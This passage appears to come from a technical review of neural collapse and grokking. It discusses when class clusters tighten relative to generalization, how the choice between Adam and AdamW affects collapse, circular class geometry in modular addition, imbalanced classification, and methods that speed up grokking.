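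The lead is also less impressive than it sounds, because it is measured from an early sign of one change to the near-completion of another. In five further runs, Golwala recorded test accuracies of 7%, 32%, 35%, 37% and 99% 200 steps after the warning, while guessing would give about 1%. So accuracy was already rising soon after the warning, and possibly before it. A single run on combining permutations of five objects had a longer lead, with the warning at step 5,400 and 95% accuracy at step 20,200.

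When the network trained on 40% or 50% of the table, the lead disappeared. Golwala takes this to mean that clustering and generalization happen almost together when data are plentiful. But those networks reached 95% accuracy at steps 3,000 and 3,100, and the method could not give a warning before step 3,000, so it had almost no chance of finding a lead.

Golwala also changed the optimizer settings when the warning appeared. Reducing weight decay from 1.0 to 0.1 delayed grokking from step 5,567 to step 16,267 on average, and cutting the learning rate tenfold prevented it in two of three runs. Golwala thinks this suggests the measure tracks a condition underlying generalization. But the interventions did not act on the clusters directly, so they show only that learning rate and weight decay still matter at that stage.

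### What the order of events can show

Even if the early decline in NCC reflects real clustering, it doesn't show that networks can generalize without collapse. Han and colleagues infer from it that collapse can lead to generalization but isn't necessary for it. But collapse could be necessary for generalization and still occur well before it.

Early collapse counts against collapse being sufficient for generalization, not against it being necessary. Rupa describes Sakamoto and Sato's work as showing that collapse is sufficient for late generalization. Han and colleagues' runs are only mild evidence against this reading, because NCC had fallen only part of the way during memorization and collapse might still bring about generalization after a delay. The networks trained on random labels are a clearer counterexample.

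Only generalization before collapse would show that collapse isn't necessary, and neither group reports that order. Clustering began before generalization in one set of runs and coincided with it in the other, and both results are consistent with collapse being necessary. The grokking runs therefore don't settle whether it is. Han and colleagues' case against necessity depends on a separate experiment, in which image classifiers trained with a penalty on collapse were about as accurate on new images as ordinary ones.

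The same test applies to flatness, which in their runs appeared together with generalization and never before it. If flatness is necessary, it has to be present as soon as the network generalizes, and this timing is compatible with that. But NCC was also low once the network generalized, so the timing is no better evidence that flatness is necessary than that collapse is. The timing makes flatness the better marker of when generalization starts, as Han and colleagues say, but something that merely accompanies generalization could be an equally good marker.

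It is also hard to establish from averaged curves that two changes happen at the same time. Suppose three runs generalize abruptly at steps 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000, and flatness improves 5,000 steps later in each. In the averages, both changes stretch over about 100,000 steps, so the 5,000-step delay is easy to miss. Yet such a delay, if consistent, would be evidence that a network can generalize before it becomes flat.

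Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, avoided this problem by dating the events in each run separately. They studied the effective rank of the weight matrices, roughly the number of independent directions a matrix uses. Their one-layer transformers all fitted the training set for addition modulo 97 within 250 steps, but 29 runs that differed only in random seed reached 95% test accuracy anywhere between steps 6,500 and 21,000. In one weight matrix, the steepest fall in rank came about 900 steps after the run reached 95% test accuracy, however late that was. The fall was therefore tied to generalization rather than memorization.

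Mehendale and Chopra also had seven networks that memorized the training set without generalizing. The rank fell by 15 to 23% in these networks, compared with about 60% in the networks that grokked. They then tested whether limiting rank from the start of training would help, as it should if a fall in rank caused grokking. Limiting the rank of the same matrix never made grokking happen sooner on average, and limiting the rank of the embedding, the table of vectors that represents the input symbols, prevented grokking in 15 of 20 runs. They conclude that the fall in rank is a signature of grokking and not its cause.

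Low-rank weights are not the same as tight clusters, so this conclusion does not carry over to collapse, but the same experimental design could be used to study it. Sakamoto and Sato shifted the time of grokking by changing weight decay, which may also affect the clusters directly, and their MNIST runs had no comparison networks that memorized without generalizing. If RNC1 fell just as far in such networks, its fall could not be what makes the others generalize.

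### The start and the end of a gradual change

Clustering and compression can take thousands of steps, so their timing relative to generalization depends on whether researchers date their start or their end. To measure how much this matters, Khanh (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, trained two-layer networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, holding the overall size of the weights at one of several levels, and tracked the effective rank of the embedding.

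The embedding kept compressing long after the network had generalized. After median test accuracy reached 90%, compression took a median of 17,000 more steps on multiplication and 18,000 on addition, about as long as the network had taken to generalize. In the addition runs that generalized fastest, the embedding's effective rank fell from about 50 at the 90% accuracy point to about 7 at the end of training.

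Khanh searched for the end of compression only after the network had generalized, so the method could not have found that compression finished first. The measured delay between generalization and the end of compression also depends on the tolerance, which sets how close the rank must come to its final value. Across tolerances, the delay ranged from 0.65 to 1.46 times the time needed to generalize, though it was always at least 10,000 steps.

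The share of compression completed before generalization depended on the architecture. It was 87% in one transformer, 66% in a fully connected network, and 25% in the same transformer after Khanh added layer normalization, which rescales the activations inside the network. If the rank falls from 50 to 10, it would be about 15 at generalization in the 87% case and 40 in the 25% case. In both cases, a researcher would say that compression comes before generalization if they date it by the start of the decline, and after if they date it by the end. These percentages come from a small number of runs, and Khanh treats the direction of the effect as more reliable than its size.

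Other grokking results also differ on timing. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), a companion paper to some of Khanh's other work, identifies a drop in a related quantity as the signal that precedes generalization. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) tracks the critical dimension, another measure of the representation, in grokking runs on several tasks, including modular addition, and finds that it decreases gradually throughout training. Khanh also cites Sivasankar's finding that a measure of wave-like structure reached its final level about 1,700 steps before grokking. The early decline in NCC that Han and colleagues saw is therefore not unusual for a measure of internal structure. They may disagree with Sakamoto and Sato partly because they give more weight to the start of a change than to its main drop.

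Khanh measured the embedding, which is at the opposite end of the network from the penultimate layer, and did not measure the scatter within classes. The audit therefore can't show that features keep collapsing after grokking, but it is a reason not to assume that NC1 has reached its final value when a network generalizes. Some of Khanh's networks stayed at a rank of about 22 after generalizing and dropped to about 4 only much later in training, so even a long plateau can be temporary.

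The audit also showed that networks can generalize before their embeddings are fully compressed. They generalized while the rank of the embedding was still three to five times its final value, so full compression was not necessary. In one setting, accuracy levelled off at about 99% and the rank stayed near 42 for the rest of the run. Embedding rank is a different property from neural collapse, however. Similar evidence that collapse is unnecessary would be a network that classifies new examples well while NC1 on its training set remains high.

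### When test accuracy falls again

A network that has grokked can lose its ability to generalize if training continues long enough. Prakash and Martin trained a three-layer fully connected network on 1,000 MNIST digits for ten million steps. Test accuracy rose late, as usual in grokking, then fell while training accuracy stayed perfect. They called this last phase anti-grokking.

*Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) places the peak in test accuracy at around one million steps and reports the same decline on modular addition. It links the decline to "correlation traps", which researchers find by randomizing a layer's weight matrix and looking for singular values too large to be due to chance. The MNIST network had almost no traps before or during grokking, and many once accuracy began to fall. According to *Late-Stage Generalization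 Collapse in Grokking* (2026), particular traps correspond to particular memorized training examples. Weight decay reduced both the number of traps and the loss of accuracy.

Anti-grokking could be a strong test of the link between collapse and generalization, because the same network first gains and then loses accuracy on real labels. If the training clusters stayed tight throughout the decline, collapse would not be enough even to preserve generalization. If they loosened as accuracy fell, that would support Sakamoto and Sato. But according to Khanh, the measures Prakash and Martin compared were weight size, activation sparsity, weight entropy and the shape of the weight spectrum. None of these describes the clusters, and there seem to be no published measurements of NC1 or RNC1 during anti-grokking.

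Extending Sakamoto and Sato's MNIST experiment could fill this gap. They also trained a fully connected network on 1,000 digits, but they stopped after 300,000 steps, well before accuracy peaked in the longer runs. The extended experiment would need to run for several million more steps and record RNC1 throughout, preferably with little or no weight decay so that the loss of accuracy is large.

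## Networks that generalize without reaching the collapsed geometry

One way to test whether networks need collapse is to penalize it during training, but a penalty changes the training objective and can affect more than the clusters. In some networks, the optimizer, task or loss prevents part of the collapsed geometry from forming without any penalty. If these networks still classify new examples well, the missing part is not necessary for generalization. However, most known cases lack NC2 or NC3, and the argument that collapse helps mainly concerns NC1.

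### Weight vectors that should sum to zero

The usual measures of collapse level off above zero, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a condition that could rule collapse out. They define NC0 as the property that the sum of all the classes' weight vectors w_1, …, w_K converges to zero.

Full collapse requires NC0, the condition that the weight vectors sum to zero. The centred class means always sum to zero, and under NC3 the weight vectors are a common multiple of those means, so they must sum to zero too. A network whose weight vectors keep a substantial sum, relative to their size, therefore can't have NC3. NC0 does not imply NC3, since vectors can sum to zero in many arrangements.

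During training with SGD, only weight decay changes the sum of the classifier's weight vectors over all classes, shrinking it towards zero. For an example with features h, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weight vector of class k is (p_k − y_k)h, where p_k is the predicted probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The probabilities and the labels each sum to one, so these gradients cancel when added over all classes. Zhao and colleagues prove that the sum of the weight vectors decays exponentially under SGD with either coupled or decoupled weight decay. If the learning rate times the weight decay is 0.0001, for example, the sum halves about every 6,900 steps without momentum.

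### How decoupled decay blocks NC0

Adam rescales each entry of the gradient separately, which destroys the cancellation. Zhao and colleagues analyze a simplified version, sign gradient descent, which keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every weight by the same amount. They fix the features in a perfectly collapsed arrangement and train only the classifier.

With ten classes, the gradient in each feature dimension is then −9g for one class and +g for each of the other nine, where g is positive. These gradients add up to zero, but their signs (one −1 and nine +1s) add up to 8, so every step pushes the sum of the weights in the same direction.

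Decoupled decay shrinks the weights but doesn't change those signs. The weights settle where the push and the shrinkage balance, and their sum there is zero only if there are two classes. According to Theorem 3.3, the squared length of the sum, divided by the number of classes K, rises from zero to (K−2)²/λ², where λ is the strength of weight decay. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the limit is 6,400.

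With coupled decay, the optimizer adds the decay term to the gradient before taking the sign. When a weight grows so large that its decay term exceeds the gradient of the loss, the sign flips and the weight shrinks. Each weight then stays close to the value at which the two terms cancel. At that value the weights are proportional to the gradients, so they sum to zero, as the gradients do. Theorem 3.4 proves that the sum vanishes under a suitable schedule of falling learning rates.

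### A difference that no prediction depends on

The sum of the weight vectors is K times their average, so NC0 measures the component that all the classes share. This component has no effect on the predicted probabilities, but Opazo found that it inflates the flatness bound B.

In Theorem 3.3, the classifier differs from a collapsed one only by this harmless component. With three classes, the weight vectors settle at (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1), each divided by λ. Subtracting their average leaves (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) and its two counterparts, again divided by λ. These vectors form a simplex ETF and line up exactly with the class means. So a network can fail NC0 and NC3 and still make the same predictions as a fully collapsed network.

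Zhao and colleagues measure NC3 as the distance between the matrix of class weights and the matrix of centred class means, after scaling each to length one. The distance is 0 for perfect alignment and about 1.4 for unrelated matrices. For ten classes, the weights in Theorem 3.3 would score 0.89, but subtracting their average, which doesn't affect predictions, would reduce this to 0. The weights of trained networks may also be misaligned in ways that do affect predictions, so measuring NC3 again after subtracting the average would show how much of the misalignment is harmless.

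### What AdamW leaves out in trained networks

For their main experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, ResNet9 and VGG9, on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. They combined six optimizers with three learning rates, six momentum values and six strengths of weight decay, for a total of 3,888 runs of 200 epochs each. They analyzed the roughly 2,500 runs that reached at least 99% training accuracy.

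The table shows results for ResNet9 on FashionMNIST. The first two rows follow the training set-up of Papyan and colleagues. The last two show the run with the lowest NC3 for each optimizer.

| Run | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, set-up of Papyan and colleagues | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW, set-up of Papyan and colleagues | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Adam, lowest NC3 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
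| AdamW, lowest NC3 | 8.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

In the last row, AdamW used a very strong weight decay of 5. Its clusters were tighter than those of the Adam run and its class means were closer to a simplex ETF, but its class weights remained poorly aligned with those means. This run therefore showed NC1 and NC2 but not NC3, which Zhao and colleagues call partial neural collapse. NC4 does not distinguish the optimizers, because it held whenever training accuracy approached 100%, regardless of the other three.

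Longer training did not produce full collapse. When Zhao and colleagues extended some AdamW runs to 2,000 epochs, NC1 and NC2 improved for some strengths of weight decay, but NC0 and NC3 barely changed. AdamW also fell short of full collapse when they trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet.

### Mixing Adam and AdamW

To test whether the missing properties matter for accuracy, Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 on MNIST with a mixture of Adam and AdamW. They used a momentum of 0.9 and a total weight decay of 0.0005, and varied the share of the decay that was coupled from none, as in AdamW, to all, as in Adam. As the coupled share grew, the network came steadily closer to collapse, especially as measured by NC0, NC2 and NC3, but validation accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that coupled decay is critical for collapse but not strictly necessary for strong generalization.

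This experiment has an advantage over a penalty on collapse because it doesn't reward the network for spreading its clusters. But MNIST is too easy to reveal much. Zhu and colleagues reached 99.60% accuracy on it with a ResNet-18, so collapse could add at most 0.4 percentage points. The result suggests that accuracy on an easy task depends little on NC2 and NC3. It is weaker evidence about whether tight clusters help, because NC1 was not among the measures that improved most.

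The effect of weight decay also varies across the mixture, even though the total stays at 0.0005. AdamW shrinks each weight by the learning rate times the weight decay at every step. Even at 0.01, the highest learning rate Zhao and colleagues used for AdamW in their main runs, a decay of 0.0005 would shrink the weights by only about 16% over 200 epochs, so the AdamW end of the mixture is close to training without weight decay. With Adam, the coupled decay can dominate the update once the gradients of the loss are small, and Adam then scales it up to almost a full step. This may explain why NC2 was worse at the AdamW end, even though AdamW reached a low NC2 with a decay of 5.

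Zhao and colleagues also trained small vision transformers on a harder task, CIFAR-10, with SGD, Adam and AdamW. AdamW gave the highest test accuracy, 83.67%. Optimizers affect accuracy in many ways, so this shows only that an optimizer that tends to block NC3 can still give the best accuracy of the three.

### Why grokking runs with AdamW can still show collapse

Sakamoto and Sato, as well as Han and colleagues, reported signs of collapse in grokking runs that used AdamW. Their results are compatible with the claim that AdamW prevents neural collapse, because variance can fall without the network converging to all four properties. Both groups measured only the features and not the class weights, so they could not have detected a failure of NC3.

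The grokking runs also applied far more total weight decay than the mixture experiment. The product of learning rate, weight decay and number of steps is 1 for the first 100,000 steps of Sakamoto and Sato's main run and 100 for Han and colleagues' full runs, compared with at most about 0.17 for the mixture. Decay alone would shrink a weight to about 37% of its size over those 100,000 steps, and to practically nothing over Han and colleagues' full runs. Tight clusters under AdamW are plausible in those conditions, as in Zhao and colleagues' run with a weight decay of 5.

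In another example, Rupa trained a small vision transformer on MNIST with AdamW. Partway through training, Rupa switched the loss from cross-entropy to squared error, which favours collapse. NC1 still levelled off between 0.015 and 0.021 and NC2 at about 0.05, and test accuracy was 98.8%.

The grokking runs are evidence about tightening clusters, not full neural collapse. Tightening clusters are enough for Sakamoto and Sato's error bound, which doesn't involve NC3. Han and colleagues' proof that collapse permits flatness assumes NC3, so it doesn't strictly apply to networks trained with AdamW. But if the weights deviate from NC3 only by the shared component, the conclusion still holds for exact relative flatness, which ignores that component.

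### Class weights on a circle

A network can generalize on modular addition without the equal angles between classes that neural collapse predicts. Tan and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to add two numbers modulo 97. The class weights settled on a circle in two dimensions, and so did the embeddings of the input numbers. Neighbouring classes on such a circle are only 3.7 degrees apart, and the most distant ones are almost opposite each other, whereas neural collapse would spread the 97 class means over 96 dimensions, with every pair about 90.6 degrees apart. Tan and colleagues cite similar circles in many earlier studies of the task and regard the circle as a precondition for the network's abrupt and perfect generalization.

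NC2 therefore does not hold, because the vectors have equal lengths, as it requires, but the angles between them are very unequal. With three classes there would be no conflict, since three evenly spaced points on a circle form a simplex ETF. NC2 concerns the class means, whereas Tan and colleagues plotted the class weights. The two have the same arrangement only if they are aligned, which the theory assumes.

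They explain the circle as a trade-off between loss and weight decay. The simplex separates the classes better and so has a lower loss. At a fixed scale of the scores, this advantage approaches a constant as the number of classes, K, grows. But the simplex needs K − 1 independent directions, while the circle needs only two.

To compare the penalties for the simplex and the circle, Tan and colleagues treat the classifier as a product of two matrices with weight decay on each. The lowest possible penalty is then proportional to the sum of the product's singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches along each independent direction. For 97 classes with weight vectors of length one, the simplex has 96 singular values of about 1.005, for a total of 96.5, while the circle has two of about 6.96, for a total of 13.9. The difference grows in proportion to K, so the weight decay needed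 to favor the circle shrinks like 1/K. The table applies the same formulas to three class counts, with the scale of the scores set to one.

| Classes | Loss advantage of the simplex | Penalty saved by the circle | Weight decay above which the circle wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 | 5.0 | 0.032 |
| 97 | 0.23 | 82.6 | 0.0028 |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 955 | 0.00025 |

Tan and colleagues use the limiting value of the loss advantage, 0.236, and so obtain a threshold of 0.0029 for 97 classes.

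The saving depends on the assumption about two matrices. With ordinary weight decay on a single matrix of class weights, the penalty is the sum of the squared weights, which is 97 for both arrangements.

The comparison of losses is also unrealistic at this scale. With 97 classes, the correct answer gets a probability of only 2.2% on the circle and 2.8% on the simplex, whereas a trained network gives it close to 100% on training examples. To reach 99%, the simplex would need scores about nine times larger, and the circle would need scores about 2,500 times larger because its neighbouring classes are so close together. Larger scores require larger weights or features, which weight decay penalizes. The trade-off therefore understates the circle's disadvantage and doesn't fully explain why networks learn it, although they are still observed to do so.

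### Whether the clusters on the circle are tight

A network can have tight clusters without the simplex, as at the optimum of Súkeník and colleagues' multi-layer model. Tan and colleagues assume something similar when they place the features of each class exactly along its weight vector, which amounts to assuming both NC1 and the alignment in NC3. They did not measure the within-class variance.

Their simplified picture of the features gives some reason for doubt. They approximate the features of an input pair by the sum of its two embeddings, and they assume that these sums all have about the same length. On the circle they derive, consecutive numbers are 7.4 degrees apart, so the 97 numbers wrap around it twice. The pair 0 + 0 has a sum of length 2 in the direction of answer 0. The pair 24 + 73 has the same answer modulo 97, but its embeddings sit at about 178 and −178 degrees, so their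 sum has a length of about 2 and points the opposite way. For some other pairs with this answer, the two embeddings nearly cancel out.

If the features were plain sums, each class would therefore be spread along a line through the origin, and NC1 would fail badly. The predictions would fail too, because a linear classifier can't give the same answer at both ends of that line. The network's nonlinear layer must correct this, but only experiments can show how tightly it clusters each class. The falling NCC in Han and colleagues' runs suggests that clusters tighten on modular arithmetic, at least relative to the distances between them.

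Features must cluster more tightly in direction when the class means lie on a circle than when they form a simplex. With a simplex, a feature vector can turn about 45 degrees towards another class before the network's answer changes, while on the circle a turn of 1.9 degrees is enough to change it. Features can still vary in length without causing errors. A network without NC2 may therefore depend more on the directional part of NC1 than a network with both properties.

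The choice of measure matters here too. For clusters of equal width around means of length one, NC1 is the same on the circle and the simplex, but NCC is about 16 times higher on the circle because neighbouring means are closer together there.

### Networks whose clusters stay loose

Only networks that generalize with loose clusters can provide evidence against the need for NC1. Rupa's study of when collapse begins provides candidates, because NC1 depended strongly on the training recipe. The main runs used cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then switched to squared error. With a five-layer network on MNIST, NC1 fell below 0.01 around epoch 300. In a run that used cross-entropy for all 600 epochs, NC1 mostly stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, with a minimum of 0.076 and a final value of 0.114. There was only one such cross-entropy run, so the exact figures could vary with the random seed.

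Weight decay had a favourable range in the same network, trained with Adam and the switch to squared error, with three seeds per setting.

| Weight decay | Runs with NC1 below 0.01 | Average epoch of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 3 of 3 | 380 |
| 0.00005 | 3 of 3 | 290 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 297 |
| 0.0005 | 0 of 3 | none (NC1 stalled near 0.03) |

The favourable range differs from one set-up to another. Zhao and colleagues got their lowest NC3 with Adam at a weight decay of 0.05, a hundred times the value that prevented collapse for Rupa. Part of the disagreement is about what counts. Rupa treats an NC1 of 0.03 as a failure to collapse, while the Adam runs that Zhao and colleagues regard as close to collapse had an NC1 of 0.04. (The two studies use different formulas, so the values are only roughly comparable.)

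The clusters stayed even looser without weight decay. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet9 on FashionMNIST with SGD and no decay for 2,000 epochs, and its NC1 was still about 0.2. With decay, the best SGD run reached 0.02 in 200 epochs. They acknowledge that collapse might still occur if training continued indefinitely, and cite a proof by Ji and colleagues (2021) that it does in a model with unconstrained features. Plain SGD without decay never changes the sum of the class weights, but that sum becomes negligible relative to the weights if they keep growing.

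Neither comparison includes test accuracy, and Rupa explicitly makes no claim about generalization. Still, a fully connected network trained on all of MNIST normally classifies about 98% of new digits correctly, so Rupa's cross-entropy network very probably generalized with an NC1 of around 0.1. If "collapse" means an NC1 below 0.01, such networks generalize without it.

They are less convincing as examples of generalization without any clustering. In Rupa's main MNIST run, NC1 had already dropped from about 0.3 at epoch 10 to about 0.1 by the end of the cross-entropy phase. Partial collapse like this is typical of practical networks. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that their deepest features usually vary less within each class than the features of earlier layers, but don't converge to exact collapse. Exact NC1 can't be necessary for generalization, because most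 networks in use don't have it. It is harder to say whether a network can generalize well when its clusters have barely tightened.

In Power and colleagues' well-known division experiment, the network grokked under Adam without weight decay, the condition in which Zhao and colleagues found the loosest clusters on images. Its clusters may still have tightened over nearly a million steps, and there seem to be no published measurements of NC1 for that run. Repeating the run and recording NC1 alongside test accuracy would show whether the network generalized while its clusters were still loose.

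## What happens when training encourages collapse

If collapse helps networks generalize, pushing a network toward it should raise accuracy on new data. Researchers have tried this by fixing the classifier in the collapsed arrangement, choosing losses that draw each class's representations closer together, and raising weight decay. Others have compressed the representations in grokking networks to make the networks generalize sooner, although that kind of compression does not necessarily bring a class's representations together.

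### Fixing the classifier as a simplex ETF

In *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, Yang and colleagues (2022) asked whether a network needs to learn its last layer. Their method sets the class weight vectors to a simplex ETF and keeps them fixed throughout training, so the feature extractor can lower the loss only by turning each class's features toward that class's vector. If it succeeds, the class means take on the simplex arrangement and line up with the weights, which gives NC2 and NC3. The method doesn't force the features of a class to a single point, but fitting the training data very closely tends to bring them together.

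Encouraging collapse does little to improve accuracy on balanced data, where all classes have the same number of examples. Zhu and colleagues fixed the classifier of a ResNet-18 as a simplex and saved over 20% of the memory without losing accuracy, but the network would have approached the same arrangement anyway. In Papyan and colleagues' noise model, a simplex is only slightly better than class means at right angles.

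Fixing the classifier matters more when some classes are rare. Suppose two classes have 1,000 training examples each and two others have ten each. Every example of a common class pushes the weight vectors of both rare classes away from its own features. The two rare classes therefore share 2,000 pushes, while only ten examples pull each one's weight vector in its own direction. Fang and colleagues showed in 2021 that, beyond a certain imbalance, the weight vectors of the rare classes merge, so the network can no longer tell those classes apart. They called this minority collapse, and a fixed classifier prevents it because its weight vectors can't move.

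The features still have to match the fixed vectors, and *BCE3S* (2025) reports that this is often difficult on imbalanced data. One remedy is to let the whole ETF rotate during training. *All-around Neural Collapse for Imbalanced Classification* (2024) instead proposes restoring collapse in the features, class means and classifier weights together.

### Whether rare classes should collapse

Hwang, Hur and Kim argue in *Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) that these methods push rare classes too strongly toward collapse. A few training images can't show how much a class varies, so collapsing their features to a single point may teach the network to ignore variation that new examples will have.

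Their argument rests on a simple model of the margin, the distance by which a new example lands on the correct side of the boundary. Let s be the spread of a class's training features and n its number of training examples. The margin is Gaussian, with

mean = γ − as and variance = σ² + φ(s)/n

Here γ is the margin at full collapse, a is the margin lost per unit of spread, σ² is noise that no amount of data removes, and φ(s)/n is the extra noise from having few examples. Hwang and colleagues assume that φ falls as s rises from zero. Some spread then reduces the margin slightly but also reduces the noise, and the noise reduction is larger when n is small. They prove that full collapse is not optimal for any class with fewer examples than some threshold.

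Take γ = 1, a = 0.5, σ² = 0.04 and φ(s) = 2e^(−2s), values picked for illustration. The threshold is then 50 examples.

| Training examples in the class | Error at full collapse | Best spread | Error at best spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.6% | 0.64 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 0.48 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 0 | 0.002% |

The theorem's conclusion depends mainly on the assumption about φ. If spread in the training features didn't reduce the noise on new examples, full collapse would be best at every n. The bound by Galanti, György and Hutter, which links variance on training examples to variance on new ones, gives no reason to expect such a benefit. The theorem therefore describes a condition under which full collapse would be harmful, and experiments are needed to show whether real networks meet it.

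Hwang and colleagues added a gate and a margin to a fixed ETF classifier. The gate switches off some features for each input, so that different classes can use different features. The margin is the amount by which the loss requires the correct class to score higher than the others. It is proportional to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of images in the class, and is about 0.47 for a class with five images and 0.12 for one with 1,280. They report that their method had the best overall accuracy of those they compared on four imbalanced image datasets, and that within-class spread increased steadily from the most common classes to the rarest.

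This is some evidence against forcing every class to collapse fully, but the gate and the margin don't only change the spread of each class's features. A larger margin keeps features farther from the boundary, which a network can achieve with either tight or loose clusters. On one of the datasets, iNaturalist-2018, a simplex couldn't be imposed because there are 8,142 classes and the network had only 2,048 features. Hwang and colleagues also trained on imbalanced data and tested on balanced data, which is a sensible way to check rare classes but doesn't measure generalization to the same distribution.

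### Losses that tighten clusters, and stronger weight decay

Training can also encourage NC1 directly by adding a multiple of ‖h(x) − μ_k‖² to the loss for every training example x of class k. This term pulls the features h(x) toward their class mean μ_k. However, a network can also reduce the term by shrinking all its features, which leaves NC1 unchanged because NC1 doesn't depend on the features' overall scale. The term also acts only on training examples, so the features may still collapse less on test examples.

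Other losses also encourage collapse without explicitly using class means. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) cites earlier work that found stronger collapse with label smoothing than with ordinary cross-entropy. Nguyen and colleagues saw higher test accuracy with label smoothing, but also weaker memorization of wrong labels, so their result doesn't show that tighter training clusters improved accuracy.

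Stronger weight decay can greatly increase test accuracy in grokking tasks. In *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026) trained two-layer networks on half of the addition table modulo 97. With a weight decay of 0.001, test accuracy was still 1.7% after 100,000 epochs. With 0.1, it reached 100%, and the networks passed 90% after 15,540 epochs on average. But weight decay shrinks the weights of every layer, and tightening the clusters is only one of its effects. On MNIST, the more collapsed networks in Zhao and colleagues' mixture experiment were hardly more accurate than the others.

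*Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* reports that grokking occurs when training favours sparse connections or low-rank weights, as it does when training favours small weights. Weak pressure of this kind can improve generalization, but training takes longer.

### Han and colleagues' claim about encouraged collapse

The most direct test would train the same network with added pressure toward collapse in some runs and against it in others, then compare accuracy. Han and colleagues claim such a result in their abstract: "Models encouraged to collapse or prevented from collapsing generalize equally well". The NeurIPS 2025 abstract contains the same sentence. But in both the February 2026 version of the paper and another version, the main text and the appendix on the collapse experiments describe only runs that prevent collapse. Han and colleagues may be counting ordinary training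 as encouragement, since it favours collapse by itself. Otherwise, neither version describes an experiment that supports the claim about encouraging collapse.

The half they do describe used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and the loss

loss = cross-entropy − c · NCC

which rewards the network for scattering the features of a class or moving the class means closer together. They trained for 250 epochs with SGD, no weight decay and c = 0.001, using three random seeds. In ordinary runs NCC stayed low. With the reward it dipped briefly and then climbed throughout training, and the angles between class means drifted far from those of a simplex. Validation accuracy was about 78% either way, and relative flatness hardly changed.

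This is the strongest result against the claim that networks need tight clusters, but it holds only in a narrow range. In single runs with c = 0.01, training became unstable and validation accuracy stayed below 60%. At 0.0001 and below, the reward had almost no effect. When Han and colleagues added randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images and adapted the network to small images, accuracy rose to 94%, but a c of 0.001 no longer raised NCC. The networks that resisted collapse were therefore the less accurate ones, trained without these standard improvements.

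NCC can also rise without any change in the predictions. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, and a ten-class classifier responds to at most ten directions among them. Features can scatter widely along the other 502 directions without changing any class score. Some of the clustering that matters for accuracy could therefore have survived, and measuring scatter separately in the directions the classifier uses would show whether it did.

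### What collapse costs on other tasks

Hui and colleagues' experiments with animals and objects suggested that collapse in the penultimate layer can hurt transfer because it erases differences within a class. Harun and colleagues looked at how the effect varies across layers and at a task for which collapse should be useful.

That task is out-of-distribution detection, in which a network must recognize that an input belongs to none of its classes. Tight clusters leave a lot of empty space between them, and an unfamiliar input that lands there is easy to spot. The opposing task is transfer, which Harun and colleagues call out-of-distribution generalization. They freeze a layer's features, train a classifier on them for new classes, and measure its accuracy.

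In one experiment, researchers trained a VGG17 network on ImageNet-100 and tested its layers on four other datasets. The more collapsed a layer was, the better it detected unfamiliar inputs (a correlation of 0.77) and the worse it transferred (−0.60). These correlations are across the layers of a single network, so they don't isolate collapse as the cause. Later layers are more collapsed, but they also differ from earlier ones in other ways, such as how specialized their features are for the original classes.

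Harun and colleagues then built networks that collapse in one place and not in another. They inserted an extra block, the projector, between the feature extractor and the classifier. The projector is a fixed simplex ETF, which encourages collapse. In the feature extractor, a second term in the loss discourages it:

penalty = −(average of log r over examples)

where r is the distance from an example's feature vector to its nearest neighbour in the batch, after scaling all vectors to length one. If r is 0.1, the example contributes 2.3. If r is 0.001, it contributes 6.9, and the penalty grows without limit as two vectors become identical. The penalty ignores class labels, but in a nearly collapsed layer an example's nearest neighbour usually comes from its own class, so the pressure falls mainly on the scatter within classes.

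Harun and colleagues use the projector for detection and the feature extractor for transfer, and they report good results on both tasks with several architectures. The harm from collapse can therefore be confined to the last part of the network. The whole network, including the collapsed part, makes the predictions for new examples of the original classes, so the design doesn't test whether such a network could do without collapse altogether.

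### Speeding up grokking by reducing dimensions

In grokking, encouraging the right geometry should shorten the delay before generalization. The largest reported speed-up is in *How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026), which penalizes hidden features for varying in too many directions. For each hidden layer, the method finds the d* directions along which the features vary most across all examples, then adds the variance along all other directions to the loss. The penalty starts after a period of ordinary training, usually 1,000 or 2,000 steps.

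The networks trained with AdamW on 30% of each table. The results table shows the average number of steps before they generalized, with the best penalty setting for each task.

| Network and task | Without penalty | With penalty | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, addition | 362,100 | 6,900 | 52 times |
| Fully connected, division | 330,900 | 8,400 | 39 times |
| Fully connected, permutations | 300,200 | 12,800 | 23 times |
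| Transformer, addition | 66,400 | 33,000 | 2.0 times |
| Transformer, division | 89,400 | 48,700 | 1.8 times |
| Transformer, permutations | 72,600 | 48,900 | 1.5 times |

The fully connected networks were very slow without the penalty, so they had a lot of room to improve. Kazanskii suggests this is one reason the gains were smaller with transformers.

On addition, the weakest compression tested (d* = 64) gave the best average, and values down to 16 also worked well. With d* of 8 or less, grokking was slower and less reliable. Grokking was also slower when the penalty started at step 500 or 1,000 than when it started between steps 2,000 and 4,000. This fits Mehendale and Chopra's finding that limiting the rank of the weights from the start never sped up grokking on average.

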